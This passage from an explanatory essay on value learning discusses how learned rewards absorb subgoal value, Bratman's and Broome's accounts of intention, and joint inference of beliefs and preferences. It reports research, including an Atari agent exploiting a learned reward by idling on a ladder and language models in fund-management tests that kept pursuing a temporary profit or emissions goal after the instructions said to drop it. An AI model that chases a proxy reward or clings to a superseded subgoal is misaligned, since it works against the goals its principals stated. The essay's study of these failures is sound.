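Common methods of learning rewards can produce this mixture. When people choose between two short stretches of behaviour, they consider where each one is heading, but the methods assume people count only the rewards within each stretch. The learned reward then includes some of the value people expect from what comes next. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder it had to climb to reach a key. The theorem doesn't cover this game,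 and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real cases, but the failure has the same form.

Rewarding subgoals can also be useful, as it was for the parking robot trained by Krishnan and colleagues. Some methods add such rewards without changing which policy is best. But a designer who uses these methods knows which rewards are extra, and a machine that learned its rewards from people's choices lacks that information.

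Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models would drop a subgoal once it had served its purpose. The models managed a simulated investment fund whose main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it owned. They first had to pursue profit as a temporary goal, for instance until the fund reached a certain size, and then sell the high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini still followed the temporary goal to a substantial degree after a profit phase of only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones, so the subgoal persisted mainly because they kept stocks they should have sold.

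In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on later models, with low emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the main one. Most models recognised when the first phase was over, but some didn't fully act on it. In a harder version, the models took over from GPT-4o mini ten rounds after it should have switched goals. When the first phase had lasted 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten more rounds. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old stocks. AI companies have since released stronger models. The instructions stated which goal was temporary, so the models failed to act on a hierarchy they had been given, and the tests provide no evidence about inferring one from a person's behaviour.

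### Intending and valuing

People also keep pursuing subgoals, and often they are right to. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom Tan Zhi-Xuan mentioned to Steiner in their 2020 exchange, has an account of why. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he rejects the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs, and argues that people are planners who often decide in advance what they will do.

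Bratman (2016) explains that a partial plan creates further problems about means and filters the possible solutions. Someone who intends to go shopping after work has to decide how to get there, and will turn down a drink that would make them miss closing time. Plans also have to satisfy norms such as means-end coherence. Metapsychology's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* gives the norm as follows: if someone intends an end and knows that a step is necessary for it, they must intend the step too. A driver who knows he needs petrol to reach the coast must therefore intend to buy some, though he may place no value on petrol itself.

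Another norm is stability. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that it can be rational for people with limited resources to resist reconsidering their plans, often out of habit and without deliberating. Suppose the driver decides on Monday to take the scenic road all week, and on Friday he takes it in fog too thick to see the view. An observer that treats the five drives as separate choices counts one decision five times, and may conclude that he likes the road for something other than its view.

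Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that intending to carry out a plan does not give a person an additional reason to do so. If it did, deciding to do something unjustified could make it the thing one ought to do. In his view, intentions only require a person to be consistent. The driver can be consistent either by buying petrol or by giving up the trip to the coast, so an assistant has no reason to keep the petrol stop once the driver has cancelled the trip.

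Intentions are still relevant to values, because people mostly make plans for things they care about. Bratman also thinks that planning helps people govern their own lives, and an assistant that questioned every step would be very annoying. An assistant should therefore normally help with the plan as it stands, and check with the person when a step seems to have lost its purpose. But it can't assume that people always intend what they think is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories differ on how intention relates to evaluative thought, and this affects whether they allow for akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. For example, a smoker may intend to buy cigarettes on the way home while thinking it would be better not to, which is hard to explain if intending something is the same as valuing it.

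### The person's own concepts

An observer may describe the layers of a plan in terms that the person wouldn't recognise. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane who doesn't know what a bike lane is. An observer that overlooks this might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

They call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal, and infer it together with the reward:

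P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Here T̃ is the person's belief about what their actions can do. Reddy and colleagues learned similar beliefs from tasks with known goals, whereas this method infers the beliefs and the goals together. In the experiments, simulated people walked through mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some blocks had notches that people could walk through, but not everyone knew this. In the hardest case, a person who preferred pink but didn't understand notches could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes, and went to yellow in the other two.

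A calculation shows how the joint inference works. It assumes that walkers who think they can reach both goals choose the one they prefer with probability 0.9, and that walkers who think they can reach only one go to that one. The table gives the probability of seeing pink once and yellow twice, as in the hardest case.

| | Understands notches | Doesn't understand notches |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
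| Prefers yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, an observer that assumes everyone understands notches gives pink a probability of 0.1, while one that considers both columns gives it about 0.83.

The models used by Rane and colleagues showed the same contrast. Of 100 people who judged the same paths, 70 per cent correctly chose pink in the hardest case, and at least 98 per cent were right in each of the other three. Their judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the model that inferred only rewards, though each correlation is based on four cases. The researchers also asked participants whether the walker knew about the notches, which may have prompted them to think of ignorance as an explanation. The researchers told the joint model which feature people might misunderstand, but they acknowledge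 that real situations have countless such features.

Allowing for ignorance also makes it easier to mistake a real preference for ignorance. A customer who avoids a bakery because she dislikes the owner might seem not to have noticed the door. The maze in which both goals were plainly reachable guards against this mistake. Without it, the joint observer in the calculation would give pink a probability of only 0.36. For the driver on the scenic road, the equivalent evidence would be that he drives past the motorway turning after a passenger points it out.
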